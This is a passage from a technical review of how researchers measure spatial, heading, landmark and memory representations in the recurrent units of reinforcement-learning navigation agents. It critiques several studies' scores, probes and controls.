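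The formula works for any variable, so it can help separate position from heading. For one place cell recorded in a small cylinder, Skaggs and colleagues found 1.82 bits of information per spike about location and 0.37 about head direction. Location and direction together gave 1.92 bits, hardly more than location alone, so the researchers concluded that the cell had no detectable preference for a direction.

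Units can rank very differently depending on the score. The table gives the scores for five idealised maps on a 30 by 30 grid, with even coverage and no smoothing. In every row except the fourth, all active squares have the same activity and the others have none.

| Where the unit is active | Mean local variance (low = consistent) | Skaggs information, bits per spike |
|---|---|---|
| Left half of the arena | 0.14 | 1 |
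| One quarter, in a corner | 0.16 | 2 |
| A patch of 3 by 3 squares in the middle | 0.26 | 6.6 |
| Everywhere, rising steadily from zero at the left wall | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Alternate squares, like a chessboard | 1.00 | 1 |

The small-patch unit is the most like a textbook place cell and has by far the highest information, but its mean local variance is worse than that of the half-arena unit, which divides the arena in two. The chessboard unit has exactly as much information as the half-arena unit, but its mean local variance is as bad as that of random noise. The steady-slope unit does well on consistency and badly on information. The meaning of a claim that units became "more spatial" therefore depends on which of these properties was measured.

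The Skaggs score can't be applied directly to a GRU unit, because the unit's activity lies between −1 and 1 and so can be negative. Skaggs and colleagues derived the formula by treating the firing rate, multiplied by a very short interval, as the probability of a spike, and a probability can't be negative. The formula also takes a logarithm, whose argument can't be negative either.

Adding a constant to remove the negative values doesn't solve this, because the score depends on the constant. Suppose a unit's activity is 1 in a quarter of the arena and −1 elsewhere. Adding 1 gives values of 2 and 0 and a score of 2 bits. Adding 2 gives 3 and 1, and the score drops to 0.21 bits. If the activity is instead −1 in that quarter and 1 elsewhere, adding 1 gives a score of 0.42 bits. The next layer of the network could use any of these versions equally well by adjusting its weights.

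The maximum score also depends on the number of squares. *Organizing space through saccades and fixations*, a study of the primate brain, points out that a cell firing in only one of $M$ equally visited squares scores $\log_2 M$ bits. The maximum is therefore 9.8 bits on a 30 by 30 grid and 6.6 bits on a 10 by 10 grid.

Short recordings inflate the information score. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, recorded hippocampal cells in nine mice running on linear tracks. The average score was higher when they used less of the data, and it stayed above zero even after they shifted each cell's activity in time relative to the mouse's position. One cell with few spikes and no significant place tuning scored higher than an active cell that was clearly tuned. Subtracting the score of the shifted data overcorrected.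 In simulations, this method recovered only 86% of the true value from a full 20-minute session, while a version that scales the subtraction separately for each cell recovered 90% from less than six minutes of data.

Researchers who study artificial agents can usually record for longer. They still have to be careful when they compare stages of training, because a skilled agent finishes its episodes sooner. If they record the same number of episodes at each checkpoint, the later recordings contain fewer steps, which alone could raise the information score.

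### Scoring heading

To map heading in the water maze, Liu and Borisyuk replaced the 900 points in the arena with 100 directions around a circle. They then treated each direction as an arrow whose length is the unit's activity relative to its average. For the $n_+$ directions with positive values, the mean resultant length is the length of the average arrow:

$$R_+ = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{\tilde a_i>0} \tilde a_i \,(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i)\right\rVert$$

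The heading score is the average of $R_+$ and the corresponding length for the negative values. A unit that is active when the agent faces roughly south-east gets a long average arrow, but a unit that is equally active when the agent faces north or south gets one of zero length because the two directions cancel. Such a unit scores low even though its activity depends strongly on heading. Liu and Borisyuk show a unit that seems to respond periodically as the agent turns and has a low score for this reason. This pattern may not be rare in a square box, since a unit that responds when the agent faces a wall head-on would peak in four directions.

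As described, the score also grows with the size of the activity. Doubling a unit's activity doubles the length of every arrow but leaves the spatial score unchanged, because the spatial score divides by the sum of squares. The mean resultant length usually used in statistics avoids this problem by dividing by the total length of the arrows.

Late in training, agents with higher scores for position or heading went straight to the platform more often, and the correlation was stronger for heading. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that heading may be more useful in this task. The platform is always near the south-east corner, so an agent that can reliably head south-east has solved most of the task. They add that the result may depend on how they defined the scores.

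Liu and Borisyuk built the direction maps with the same equations as the water-maze heatmaps, so these maps too would partly show how long the agent faced each direction. An agent that circles the box faces all four walls for similar lengths of time, so a unit with constant activity would score close to zero. If the agent instead goes straight to the platform, it spends much of its time facing south and east, and the same unit would get a long average arrow. Direct navigation would then raise the heading score even if no unit had changed. The size of this effect depends on how far the units' average activity is from zero, and recalculating the maps with the other divisor would measure it.

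### Sorting heatmaps into clusters

Scores measure how orderly a heatmap is but not what it shows. Liu and Borisyuk used k-means clustering to find common patterns in the heatmaps from the shortcut maze. Each heatmap is treated as a list of 900 numbers. The algorithm starts with $k$ centres, assigns each heatmap to the nearest centre, replaces each centre with the average of its assigned heatmaps, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. They set $k = 12$ and included the heatmaps of all agents at all 36 checkpoints.

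The 12 centres formed six pairs, and the two centres in each pair looked roughly the same but with opposite signs. Two pairs highlighted the corridor, and a third highlighted both the corridor and the entrance that the long route uses. Another two highlighted the corner with the target, and the last seemed to follow edges. The units in each pair were split about evenly between its two centres.

This mirroring is expected. A GRU network behaves exactly as before if a unit's activity changes sign, along with the weights that produce its new value and its outgoing weights. Random starting weights make either sign equally likely. So a unit whose activity falls in the corridor is as informative as one whose activity rises there, and the 12 clusters amount to six features. The pairs would probably appear in any large collection of GRU units, whether or not the agents had learned to navigate.

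Liu and Borisyuk value clustering because it brings out features that are hard to see in noisy single units. The cluster centres are much clearer than many of their members, since every cluster contains both consistent and noisy heatmaps. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that a network could likewise combine several noisy units to transmit a clear feature. This is possible, but the clustering doesn't show it, because each centre is an average over many agents and checkpoints, and noise that cancels across all of them may not cancel within one agent's 64 units. K-means also assigns every heatmap to a cluster, even if it fits poorly.

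The mix of clusters changed with training. Units with the clearest preference for the target's corner were most common at the start and then declined, while units sensitive to the long route's entrance became more common. Liu and Borisyuk propose that an agent first needs to know where the target is, and that this matters less once it knows the routes. The increase in entrance-sensitive units fits that account. But the agent's movements also change over the same period, from wandering to regular trips through the entrance, and this alone could change the heatmaps.

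### When spatial tuning appears

In the shortcut maze, mean local variance fell sharply early in training, while the agents were learning the long route, and then levelled off. Shortcut use kept improving long after that. By the end of training, agents that had encountered an open gap in 10% of their training episodes took it about half the time, and those that had encountered it in 30% or more took it nearly every time. The water-maze scores followed a similar pattern, changing little after about 1 million of the 3 million training steps.

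Liu and Borisyuk conclude that spatially consistent activity is necessary for basic navigation but insufficient for advanced strategies. Its insufficiency is well supported, because the agents had consistent heatmaps long before they used the shortcut reliably. The evidence that it is necessary is only correlational. Consistency and skill developed together, but this would also happen if skill produced the consistency.

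Training could make a unit's heatmap more spatially consistent just by changing the agent's paths. For example, a unit might respond only to heading and be most active when the agent faces east. An untrained agent turns at random and faces every direction everywhere, so the unit's heatmap is noisy. A trained agent faces east for most of its time in the corridor, because the target is at the right-hand end. The same unit's heatmap now shows high activity in the corridor and scores as spatially consistent, though the unit's response to heading has not changed. Liu and Borisyuk warn in their discussion that one can mistake a change in behaviour for a change in representation. To address this, they replayed a prescribed trajectory for a measure based on the whole hidden state, but not for mean local variance.

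Recurrent units are also harder to map because their activity depends on how the agent arrived. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) describes a recurrent model that learned to predict movements through a branching maze. Some of its hidden units responded to whole regions of the maze and others to single end points or particular paths. The paper attributes part of this tuning to the accumulated path. If an agent always reaches a place by the same route, a heatmap can't distinguish a unit that responds to the place from one that responds to the route.

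Smoothing makes any heatmap look more consistent, even one with no spatial structure. If each square held an independent random number, the mean local variance would be about 0.97. Gaussian smoothing with a width of 20 units, or two squares, would lower it to about 0.6. That is still far from the values for clearly spatial maps in the table, so smoothing alone can't explain the most orderly units. Smoothing matters more when coverage also changes. Once an agent keeps to a few routes, it leaves more of the floor unvisited, and the weighted average fills those squares with smooth patches. Shorter episodes have the opposite effect, because averaging over fewer steps leaves more noise. The net effect is hard to guess, but running the same analysis on activity shifted in time relative to position would measure it.

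Spatial tuning can keep changing after performance levels off. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, a network without recurrence learned to predict what an agent would see next in a corridor. Its error dropped quickly and then stayed roughly constant, while the spatial tuning of its units kept changing and fewer of them remained active. The early plateau in the shortcut maze may therefore be specific to the network, task and score used there.

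### Place-like units from a built-in sequence

In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) built an agent whose memory connections stay fixed during training. The agent searches for an invisible reward in a maze of 19 by 19 tiles, 15% of which are walls, and sees the maze through a first-person camera. A frozen image network processes each view, and a trainable layer reduces the result to 16 features. A high threshold keeps these features silent most of the time, with only about 2.5% active.

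Each feature feeds its own chain of 71 units. A signal enters the first eight units of the chain and then moves one place along at every step. If $u(t)$ is the feature's activity at step $t$, unit $k$ holds

$$x_k(t) = \sum_{s=\max(1,\,k-7)}^{k} u(t-s)$$

so the 40th unit is active if the feature was active between 33 and 40 steps ago. The full memory has 16 × 71 = 1,136 such units. A trainable network then uses them to choose actions and estimate the return, as in the other agents.

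These units are designed to record how long ago the agent saw something and have no built-in representation of position, but after training many of them had localised place fields. The features had come to respond to views from a few locations, and the agent had settled into habitual routes, so it was usually in the same area a given number of steps after a given view. Fields were broader further along the chain, and spatial information was greatest about 16 steps after the input. Lin and colleagues point out that late units remain informative only if the agent's paths converge. When they moved the reward to another corner, the fields moved too, which is direct evidence that regular paths can make units that record elapsed time appear to encode place.

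Lin and colleagues also trained an agent with an LSTM of about the same number of trainable parameters. With the sparse features, the chain agent succeeded in 86% of episodes and the LSTM agent in 56%. When they removed the threshold to make the features dense, the LSTM agent succeeded in 93% and the chain agent in 71%. The units of that LSTM agent, the most successful in the comparison, had no localised fields, so it navigated without units that resemble place cells.

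Localised fields thus seem to depend more on the architecture and its input than on how well the agent navigates. The agents whose fields Lin and colleagues compared differed in both memory and input density, so we can't tell which of the two matters more. They also moved differently, with the LSTM agent's routes converging less, perhaps because it relied more on searching by sight. Both agents had learned their way around, even though one had many place-like units and the other had none, so looking only for such units is not a reliable way to tell whether an agent has learned to navigate.

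Lin and colleagues tested whether spatial units matter for behaviour, which most studies of single units do not do. In the first layer after the memory, which has 128 units, they shuffled the outgoing weights of the 32 units with the highest spatial information. The average path grew from 1,065 to 2,794 frames, and the success rate fell by 4.9%. Shuffling the weights of the 32 units with the lowest spatial information did not harm performance.

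The test shows that the high-scoring units contribute to navigation, but not that their spatial tuning is the reason. Lin and colleagues measured information in bits per step, which is the Skaggs score multiplied by the unit's average activity, so a unit that is twice as active everywhere scores twice as high. The 32 highest-scoring units may therefore have been the most active ones, whose weights would matter most whatever they encoded. Shuffling equally active units with less spatial tuning would be a better comparison. This also complicates their finding that spatial information increases from layer to layer, since average activity may differ between layers.

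Other work also ties spatial tuning to network design. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports that place-like and grid-like units appeared together in a predictive network where each unit either only excites or only inhibits others. Simply connecting two networks that each produce one type did not have this effect.

How much of the maze an agent can see also affects the spatial information in its units. Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, trained agents in a small T-shaped maze where cues near the start help to determine which arm holds the reward. The agents had either a GRU or no recurrent layer, and saw either the whole maze or only a small area around them. Spatial information in the layer after the GRU was highest in the recurrent agents with the restricted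 view.

The comparison with the non-recurrent agents is hard to interpret because, with the restricted view, those agents failed part of the task and tended to turn right regardless of the cue. Recurrent agents with the full view learned the task, so their lower scores are better evidence that tuning becomes more specific when an agent has to remember what it saw. Even so, an agent that walks straight up a corridor and turns once is at nearly the same place in every trial after a given number of steps, so a unit whose activity depended only on the number of steps would have a sharp place field.

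## Testing for sensitivity to landmarks, targets and collisions

Unlike position and heading, which change gradually as an agent moves, a landmark is either present or absent, so the simplest test is to compare recordings of a unit with and without it. A difference may mean that the agent reacts to the landmark only while it is in view, remembers it once it is out of view, or uses it to work out its own position. Researchers can test for a reaction by changing the landmark while keeping the agent's path the same. Evidence of memory requires a difference that persists when the agent's current observations are identical in both recordings. To test whether the agent locates itself by the landmark, researchers can move the landmark and check whether the agent's position signal and route shift to match.

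### The landmark sensitivity score

For each unit, Liu and Borisyuk made one heatmap from the 50 shortcut-maze test episodes in which the pink wall fills the gap and another from the 50 in which the gap is open. Their landmark sensitivity score is the absolute difference between the two maps. They judged by eye that the maps are clearly distinct when the score exceeds about 20, and they treat units above that cut-off as landmark-sensitive.

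They don't spell out how the differences in 900 squares become one number. If they scaled both maps to a mean of zero and a variance of one, as they did with their other heatmaps, the cut-off makes most sense as a Euclidean distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_g \left(H_{\text{closed}}(g) - H_{\text{open}}(g)\right)^2} = \sqrt{1800\,(1-r)}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the maps. Two unrelated maps would score about 42, and a score of 20 would mean a correlation of 0.78. On this reading, the score misses uniform changes in activity. Scaling subtracts each map's average, so a unit whose activity is 0.5 higher everywhere when the gap is closed would score zero, even though its activity would be an excellent indicator of whether the gap is closed. Liu and Borisyuk mention comparing average activity as an alternative, and both measures would be worth reporting.

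The agents were trained with a probability $p$ of an open shortcut between 0.1 and 0.8, so the pink wall was present in between 90% and 20% of training episodes. The average score fell early in training, while the heatmaps were becoming spatially consistent, and then rose again. The dip was smallest at $p = 0.1$, where agents meet the wall most often. Agents with $p = 0.2$ already looked more like those with 0.5 or 0.8. Agents with higher $p$ learned to use the shortcut sooner and later overtook the others. By the end of training, agents that took the open shortcut nearly every time had average scores above 20.

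Liu and Borisyuk conclude that exposure to a landmark helps an agent encode it, but that using it to navigate matters more. They suspect that networks first learn to encode location at the expense of other information, and that this loss is smaller when the agent sees the wall often. They also predict a similar reversal in people. Among inexperienced navigators, those from places with stable landmarks should know landmarks better, but among experienced navigators, those from places that are harder to navigate should know them better.

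The early dip may come from noise in the maps. Two maps from different episodes differ somewhat even if the wall has no effect on the unit. This chance difference is large at first because agents wander and their maps are noisy. It shrinks as the maps become consistent, which would lower the score. Noise doesn't explain why the dip is smaller at $p = 0.1$, but the chance difference is easy to measure by computing the same score between two halves of the closed episodes.

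### Separating colour, passage and route

Liu and Borisyuk acknowledge that the pink wall disappears exactly when the gap opens, so both the colour code and the distances on some sight lines change. A line that used to end at the pink wall now ends at the outer wall behind the corridor, 50 units further away if the agent faces it head-on. An agent that received no colour information could still detect the gap, so a "landmark-sensitive" unit may be responding to the opening rather than to a landmark.

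The agent's route changes too, which is a serious problem for the conclusion about use. An agent that ignores the gap takes the same route in both sets of episodes, but one that uses the shortcut approaches the gap when it is open and passes it when it is closed. The agent that uses the shortcut therefore faces different ways at the same spot, so a unit that responds only to heading would have two different maps and a high score. The maps would also differ on floor that the agent visits in only one condition. The score could therefore rise with shortcut use even if no unit's response to the wall had changed.

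Two more kinds of episode would separate colour from passage:

| | Gap closed | Gap open |
|---|---|---|
| **Pink** | Pink wall in the gap (original) | No wall in the gap; pink paint on the outer wall behind it |
| **White** | White wall in the gap | No wall in the gap, no pink (original) |

Let $A_{PC}$ be a unit's activity at some square in the pink, closed condition, and similarly for the other three. The effects of colour and passage are

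$$\text{colour} = \tfrac12\left[(A_{PC}-A_{WC}) + (A_{PO}-A_{WO})\right]$$

$$\text{passage} = \tfrac12\left[(A_{PC}-A_{PO}) + (A_{WC}-A_{WO})\right]$$

Adding them gives $A_{PC}-A_{WO}$, the original comparison. With only the two original conditions, a unit that responds only to colour therefore looks the same as one that responds only to the opening. A unit whose two effects are equal and opposite would appear to respond to neither.

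Replaying a fixed trajectory that stays below the corridor would remove the effect of the route, because the agent can follow it whether or not the gap is open. While the gap is out of view, all four conditions produce identical observations, so any remaining difference in the hidden states must come from memory.

The two new conditions also test the agents' behaviour. Agents trained in the original maze have never seen a white wall in the gap. If such an agent heads for the wall and bumps into it, it was relying on the absence of pink, whereas if it goes the long way round, it was relying on distance.

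To test whether the colour effect depends on using colour or only on seeing it, one could train two groups of agents that see pink equally often. Pink would always mean that the gap is closed for the first group, and colour would be unrelated to whether the gap is open for the second. If Liu and Borisyuk are right, the colour effect should become strong only in the first group. They propose a different test, which is to move trained agents to another task that requires landmarks.

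### Rotating and removing landmarks

Neuroscientists have long dealt with similar problems by moving a cue without changing the shape of the enclosure. Smith, Wood and Dudchenko (2021), in *The stimulus control of local enclosures and barriers*, describe the standard design. A rat explores a cylinder with a single card on its wall. The experimenter takes the rat out, moves the card 90 degrees around the wall, and returns the rat, then puts the card back for a third session. Place fields typically rotate 90 degrees with the card and then rotate back. This is stronger evidence than a change in activity alone, because the experimenter can predict where each field should go.

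A field that has moved may have rotated with the rest of the map, or a new map may have replaced the old one, which neuroscientists call remapping. *Hippocampal remapping as hidden state inference* explains that to distinguish these cases, one must look for a single rotation that restores the fields' original arrangement. *Solving Navigational Uncertainty Using Grid Cells on Robots* provides an artificial example, in which a model of grid cells controlled a robot (without reinforcement learning). After a cue card moved by 90 degrees, the correlation between the old and new firing maps was only 0.057, but it rose to 0.60 when one map was rotated by 90 degrees. The correlation was also 0.60 after the card returned to its first position, so the rotated map matched about as well as a repeat of the original condition.

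Rotation can also separate the effect of a surface cue from that of a structural one. Smith and colleagues recorded 130 place cells and 30 head-direction cells in an octagonal arena where the only directional cue was either a card or a barrier. They rotated each cue by 90 degrees and found that the two had comparable control over the cells. This may not hold for place cells near a barrier, since in an earlier experiment by another group only the fields close to a transparent barrier followed it.

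When cues conflict, place cells don't all follow the same one. *Hippocampus Maintains a Coherent Map Under Reward Feature–Landmark Cue Conflict* reports recordings from 232 place cells in four animals on a circular track, where the track's textures were put in conflict with more distant landmarks. The mean vector length, which is 1 if all fields rotate by the same angle, was 0.92 and 0.95 between sessions with the normal arrangement. It fell to 0.24 and 0.60 in the two conflict sessions because some fields followed the textures and others followed the distant landmarks. In *The medial entorhinal cortex is necessary for the stimulus control*, when experimenters rotated nearby objects, some place fields in healthy mice followed the objects and others remapped. Averaging over a network's units could hide a similar split.

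The simplest manipulation is to remove a cue. Hetherington and Shapiro removed one of three cards from a square box, an experiment that *Modeling place field activity with hierarchical slow feature analysis* reproduces in simulation. Place fields near the missing card lost more of their firing than fields near a remaining one. Some simulated cells instead gained a second, symmetrical field, or their field moved to a place with a similar view. In the shortcut maze, the equivalent manipulation is to put a white wall in the gap, because opening the gap also changes the geometry.

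Copying the basic rotation experiment in the water maze would be pointless, however. The box is square, the poster is its only distinguishing feature, and the agent senses only what is in front of it. Because the platform is invisible, moving the poster from the north wall to the east wall is equivalent to turning the whole box. If the agent began with an empty memory and its starting positions were rotated to match, it would receive exactly the same observations until it expected to find the platform. Its maps would have to rotate whatever its units encode, and it would head for the south-west corner instead of the south-east one.

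Rats are different because they have their own sense of direction, which can disagree with the card. Smith and colleagues carried their rats to the arena in a covered bucket by a varying route to weaken that sense. For an agent, the experimenter has to create the disagreement, for example by moving the poster halfway through an episode. If the agent relies on memory alone, its position signal should keep its original orientation. If it uses the poster to correct itself, the signal should rotate once the poster comes back into view, including in parts of the box far from the poster.

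### What the water-maze agents' searches add

The seven versions of the water maze provide evidence about cues from behaviour alone. The versions differ only in their cues, so an opening can't explain differences in behaviour. When the wall colours make every corner look different, an agent can go straight to the platform.

With two symmetric colours, the box looks the same after a half turn, so the first corner a trained agent tries is correct half the time. With one colour, the platform is in the first corner it tries in a quarter of episodes, in the second in another quarter, and in the third or fourth in the other half. Liu and Borisyuk's path classifier gave almost the same proportions, labelling 25% of episodes as direct, 25% as corner tests and 50% as circling.

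The share of episodes in which the agent tries the right corner first (100%, 50% or 25%) thus measures how far the cues narrow down its position, and is a useful check on a recording. In the symmetric version, heatmaps restricted to the time before the first corner test should look the same when rotated by 180 degrees, apart from sampling noise. Once the agent has found the first corner empty, a unit that retains this information could respond differently in the two halves of the box. Going to the opposite corner doesn't prove that the agent has such a memory, because a fixed rule of turning round and crossing the box would produce the same path.

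Corner tests in the poster versions are harder to interpret. An agent can't turn and move forward in the same step, so looking for the poster takes time. It may be faster to try the corner ahead and turn only if that fails. An agent that tests a corner might therefore be able to locate itself by the poster but have no incentive to look for it. Placing a trained agent facing the poster would remove the need to search for it and make failures more informative.

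Some agents in the symmetric version deteriorated late in training and stopped moving effectively. An analysis of cues should exclude their recordings, because an agent that barely moves gathers little information about any cue.

### Collision units in the blind agent

The blind agent cannot see landmarks, but it can bump into walls. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe on a million recorded steps to predict from the LSTM's state whether the agent's last action had caused a collision. The probe was right on 98% of 20,000 test steps from houses that were new to both the agent and the probe. The researchers compare this with 50% for random guessing, but a fairer baseline is always giving the more common answer, which is right more than 50% of the time unless exactly half the steps are collisions.

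To find out how many of the 3,072 units the probe needed, they fitted it again with a sparsity penalty:

$$\min_{w,b}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P(y_n \mid h_n) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{3072} |w_j|$$

The first term measures how badly the probe predicts the recorded answers $y_n$, and the second penalizes the size of its weights. The penalty is $\lambda$ per unit of size, however small the weight already is, so a weight that doesn't improve the predictions enough to offset its penalty goes to exactly zero. A penalty on squared weights would leave thousands of tiny weights in the probe, because squaring makes the penalty on them almost zero.

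Wijmans and colleagues first scaled every unit to the same mean and variance. Otherwise a unit with a small range would need a large weight to have the same influence, and the penalty would remove it even if it was informative. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1,000. For each value, they ranked the units by weight and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 99% of that probe's performance. They then chose the value that gave the lowest count without reducing accuracy much. Ten units were enough for 96% accuracy.

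That is a striking reduction, even though the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. But more than ten units may carry the information. If two units carry the same signal, the penalty is the same whether the probe uses one or splits the weight between them, and the probe often keeps just one. Repeating the search without the first ten units would show how many others could replace them.

A two-dimensional t-SNE plot of these ten units' activity, which keeps similar states close together, has four clusters. One contains collisions, one contains successful forward steps, and two contain turns. The agent receives its previous action as an input, so it needs no memory to separate turns from forward steps, and it needs only its previous position to separate blocked forward steps from successful ones. Testing whether the agent remembers where it hit a wall would require predicting collisions that happened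 many steps earlier.

### Targets and obstacles in agents that can see

*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) applied probes to agents with cameras in simulated rooms. Some agents were trained to find a named object, such as a bowl, and others to reach a point, given its distance and direction at every step. Each agent had a GRU with 512 units and an image network that was either pretrained on photographs and frozen, or small and trained with the rest of the agent. The better object-finding agent succeeded in 46% of episodes and the better point-finding agent in 93%.

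Skilled agents seldom collide or retrace their steps, so their own runs contain few examples of either for a probe to learn from. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore had a person steer through the rooms, bumping into things and revisiting places on purpose, and fed the resulting views to every network, including untrained controls. Because all the networks received the same views, differences between trained and untrained ones can't come from their routes. The probes were gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can find nonlinear relationships. The team fitted them on about 28,000 recorded steps and tested them on 20,000 from other rooms.

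The probes were more accurate in the better object-finding agent than in the controls at predicting whether the target was visible, whether nearby locations were reachable, and whether the agent had been in its current place before. For the reachability of a location directly ahead, the area under the ROC curve was 0.75, meaning the probe would rank a random reachable case above a random blocked one 75% of the time. Predictions were most accurate in front of the agent and less accurate behind it, as expected if they depend mainly on the current view.

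To identify the units responsible, Dwivedi and colleagues used Shapley values. The idea is to give the probe its units one at a time and note how much its prediction changes when unit $i$ arrives, then average this over all $M!$ possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[f\big(P_i^R \cup \{i\}\big) - f\big(P_i^R\big)\right]$$

$P_i^R$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in order $R$, and $f$ is the probe's expected output given those units. Unit 10 was the most relevant to target visibility and was more active when the target was visible. Unit 402 was among the most relevant to obstacles and was active when the way ahead was blocked. Removing the units relevant to target visibility hurt the agent's performance more than removing random units, so the agent apparently uses them.

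These units may simply react to the camera image. In Dwivedi and colleagues' example for unit 10, activity is negative when the bowl is about 3 metres away and positive when it is about 1 metre away, so the unit could be tracking how near the target is or how large it appears in the image. Comparing activity when the target is visible with activity when it is at the same distance but hidden behind another object would separate the effect of visibility from that of distance. Recording after the agent turns away would show whether the unit retains information about the target.

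The point-finding agents show why untrained controls matter. Probes predicted reachable locations in all directions from these agents' hidden states, but also from those of untrained networks. When Dwivedi and colleagues replaced the location input with noise, the probe did no better on the agent with the pretrained image network than on its control, because features learned from photographs were already enough to detect an obstacle ahead. When the camera image was blanked instead, the probe did best behind the agent, probably because a change in distance to the goal implies that the agent has just come from that direction.

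Shapley values also describe the probe, and not necessarily the agent. For predicting how far a point-finding agent had come from its start, the top-ranked unit had a variance of only about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. A decision tree can split on differences that small, but they probably have little effect on the layers that choose the agent's actions.

Collisions were hard to predict from the hidden states of any of these agents, whereas the probe of the blind agent reached 98% accuracy. These agents could have detected collisions, because a blocked step leaves the camera image unchanged. But an agent that can see a wall has less need to remember hitting it, so the difference fits the idea that memory keeps what the task requires. However, the two studies also differ in the amount of data, the type of probe and who chose the actions. Running the blind agent's probe on a sighted agent's own episodes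 would be a better comparison.

### Cues that have gone out of view

Memory is much easier to test with a cue that lasts only one step. Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, put an agent with a 380-unit LSTM in a T-shaped maze with coloured walls. Halfway up the stem, the agent receives a low or high "tone", a single number that indicates which arm holds the rewards. This input is zero on the following steps. The agent must choose an arm 5 steps after the tone and reaches the last reward after 18. Agents with an LSTM learned to choose correctly every time, while networks with a GRU or a simpler recurrent layer did poorly.

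Jude and Hennig scored each unit with two indices borrowed from work on rats:

$$DI_{\text{turn}} = \frac{F_{\text{right}} - F_{\text{left}}}{F_{\text{right}} + F_{\text{left}}}, \qquad DI_{\text{phase}} = \frac{F_{\text{cue}} - F_{\text{choice}}}{F_{\text{cue}} + F_{\text{choice}}}$$

$F_{\text{right}}$ and $F_{\text{left}}$ are the unit's average activity between the tone and the junction on runs that end in a right or left turn. $F_{\text{cue}}$ and $F_{\text{choice}}$ are its activity where the tone plays and at the junction. More units had a strong preference for a phase than for a turn, as in the rat hippocampus.

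Only the turn index can be evidence that a unit remembers the tone. The phase index compares two places, so an ordinary place-like unit with its field at the first would score 1 even if the tone had no effect on it. The turn index has a smaller flaw, which is that its average includes the step on which the tone sounds. Without that step it would be a clean test of memory, because the agent moves up the same stem past the same walls on every run. Its inputs are then identical until it turns, and a difference between left and right runs can only come from what it remembers. However, a well-trained agent always turns the way the tone indicates, so the index can't distinguish a memory of the tone from a decision to turn. Runs on which the agent turns the wrong way could separate the two.

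(Like the Skaggs score, both indices break down if activity can be negative. A unit with averages of 0.5 and −0.4 would score 9 on a scale that is supposed to stop at 1.)

Jude and Hennig also found that 163 of the 380 units had a place field at the start of the maze, and that 59.5% of these were active there only in connection with rewards on one particular arm. Since each run ends where it began, these units may well encode the arm from which the agent has just returned. Jude and Hennig interpret them as encoding the destination, but the rewarded arm is random on each run and the tone comes halfway up the stem, so an agent at the start can't know where it will have to go.

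Penzkofer, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, tested memory for an object. In the grid world MemoryS11, the agent has to find out whether a target object is a ball or a key, go down a corridor, and choose the matching object at the end. An agent without memory picks one at random. CORA's memory is a vector of 571 numbers that follows a fixed rule:

$$m_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma\, C\, m_t$$

$x_t$ encodes the current view, $C$ is a fixed matrix that marks the passage of time, and $\gamma = 0.95$ makes old observations fade. After 13 steps, about the length of an average episode, an observation still has half its original strength.

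A linear probe on the final memory of five CORA agents identified the target in 98.8% of cases on average. For agents with Mamba2, a trained recurrent network, it did so in 79.3% of cases according to the results table (80.2% in the text). Always guessing "ball" would have scored 51.6%. The CORA result is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning leads an agent to remember, because CORA's rule retains recent observations whether or not they are useful.

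The timing of the probe is also a problem, because at the end of an episode the agent is beside the object it has chosen. If it has chosen correctly, that object matches the target, so a probe could succeed by identifying the object in front of the agent. This would explain why the accuracies are close to the agents' average returns, 95.7% for CORA and 76.0% for Mamba2, but so would agents failing when they have forgotten the target. Probing halfway down the corridor, when neither the target nor the choices are in view, would distinguish between these explanations.

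A researcher can also withhold a cue on some trials to test whether an agent keeps track of its location or only reacts to the cue. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained an agent on a straight track where it earns a reward by stopping in a certain zone. The agent receives its speed at every step, and on half of the trials it also receives a signal when it is in the zone. On the other half, it has to work out how far it has come by adding up its speeds. It learned to stop in the right place on both kinds of trial, and still did so at speeds that were not used in training, so it wasn't just counting steps.

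The main pattern in the network's activity varied with location in a similar way with and without the cue, so the agent kept track of its location even on trials where it could have waited for the cue. When Hawes and Nolan held this pattern at values for a location far from the zone, the agent did not stop anywhere on the track, even on trials with the cue. It responded to the cue only when they set the pattern to values for a location close to the zone.

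## Decoding position, past path and intended route from the whole hidden state

A decoder that reads the whole hidden state can recover position even in an agent without place-like units. But with 512 or 3,072 input values, it can also predict well for reasons unrelated to memory or planning, so the result depends heavily on how the researcher tests the decoder and what they compare it with.

### Fitting and testing a decoder

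The researcher runs the trained agent with its weights frozen and stores pairs $(h_n, y_n)$, where $h_n$ is the hidden state at some step and $y_n$ is the fact to predict, such as where the agent was 50 steps earlier. Ridge regression then finds the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert y_n - W h_n - b \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared prediction error and the second penalises large weights. If $H$ and $Y$ are the recorded states and targets with their averages subtracted, one row per recording, the solution is

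$$W^\top = (H^\top H + \alpha I)^{-1} H^\top Y$$

Without the penalty ($\alpha = 0$), a unit that never changes would put a row of zeros in $H^\top H$, and the inverse wouldn't exist. Simmons-Edler and colleagues chose ridge regression partly because some of their agents' GRU units stay inactive for entire episodes. Any positive $\alpha$ makes the inverse exist, but a very large one shrinks all the weights towards zero, so the researcher should choose $\alpha$ using recordings outside the test set.

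Researchers then test the decoder on recordings they did not use to fit it. Three studies, of the foraging agents, the blind agent and a simulated drone, divided their data in different ways. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied the drone in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. The drone flies across a square airspace and has to avoid other aircraft. A random seed determines the start, the destination and the traffic in each episode.

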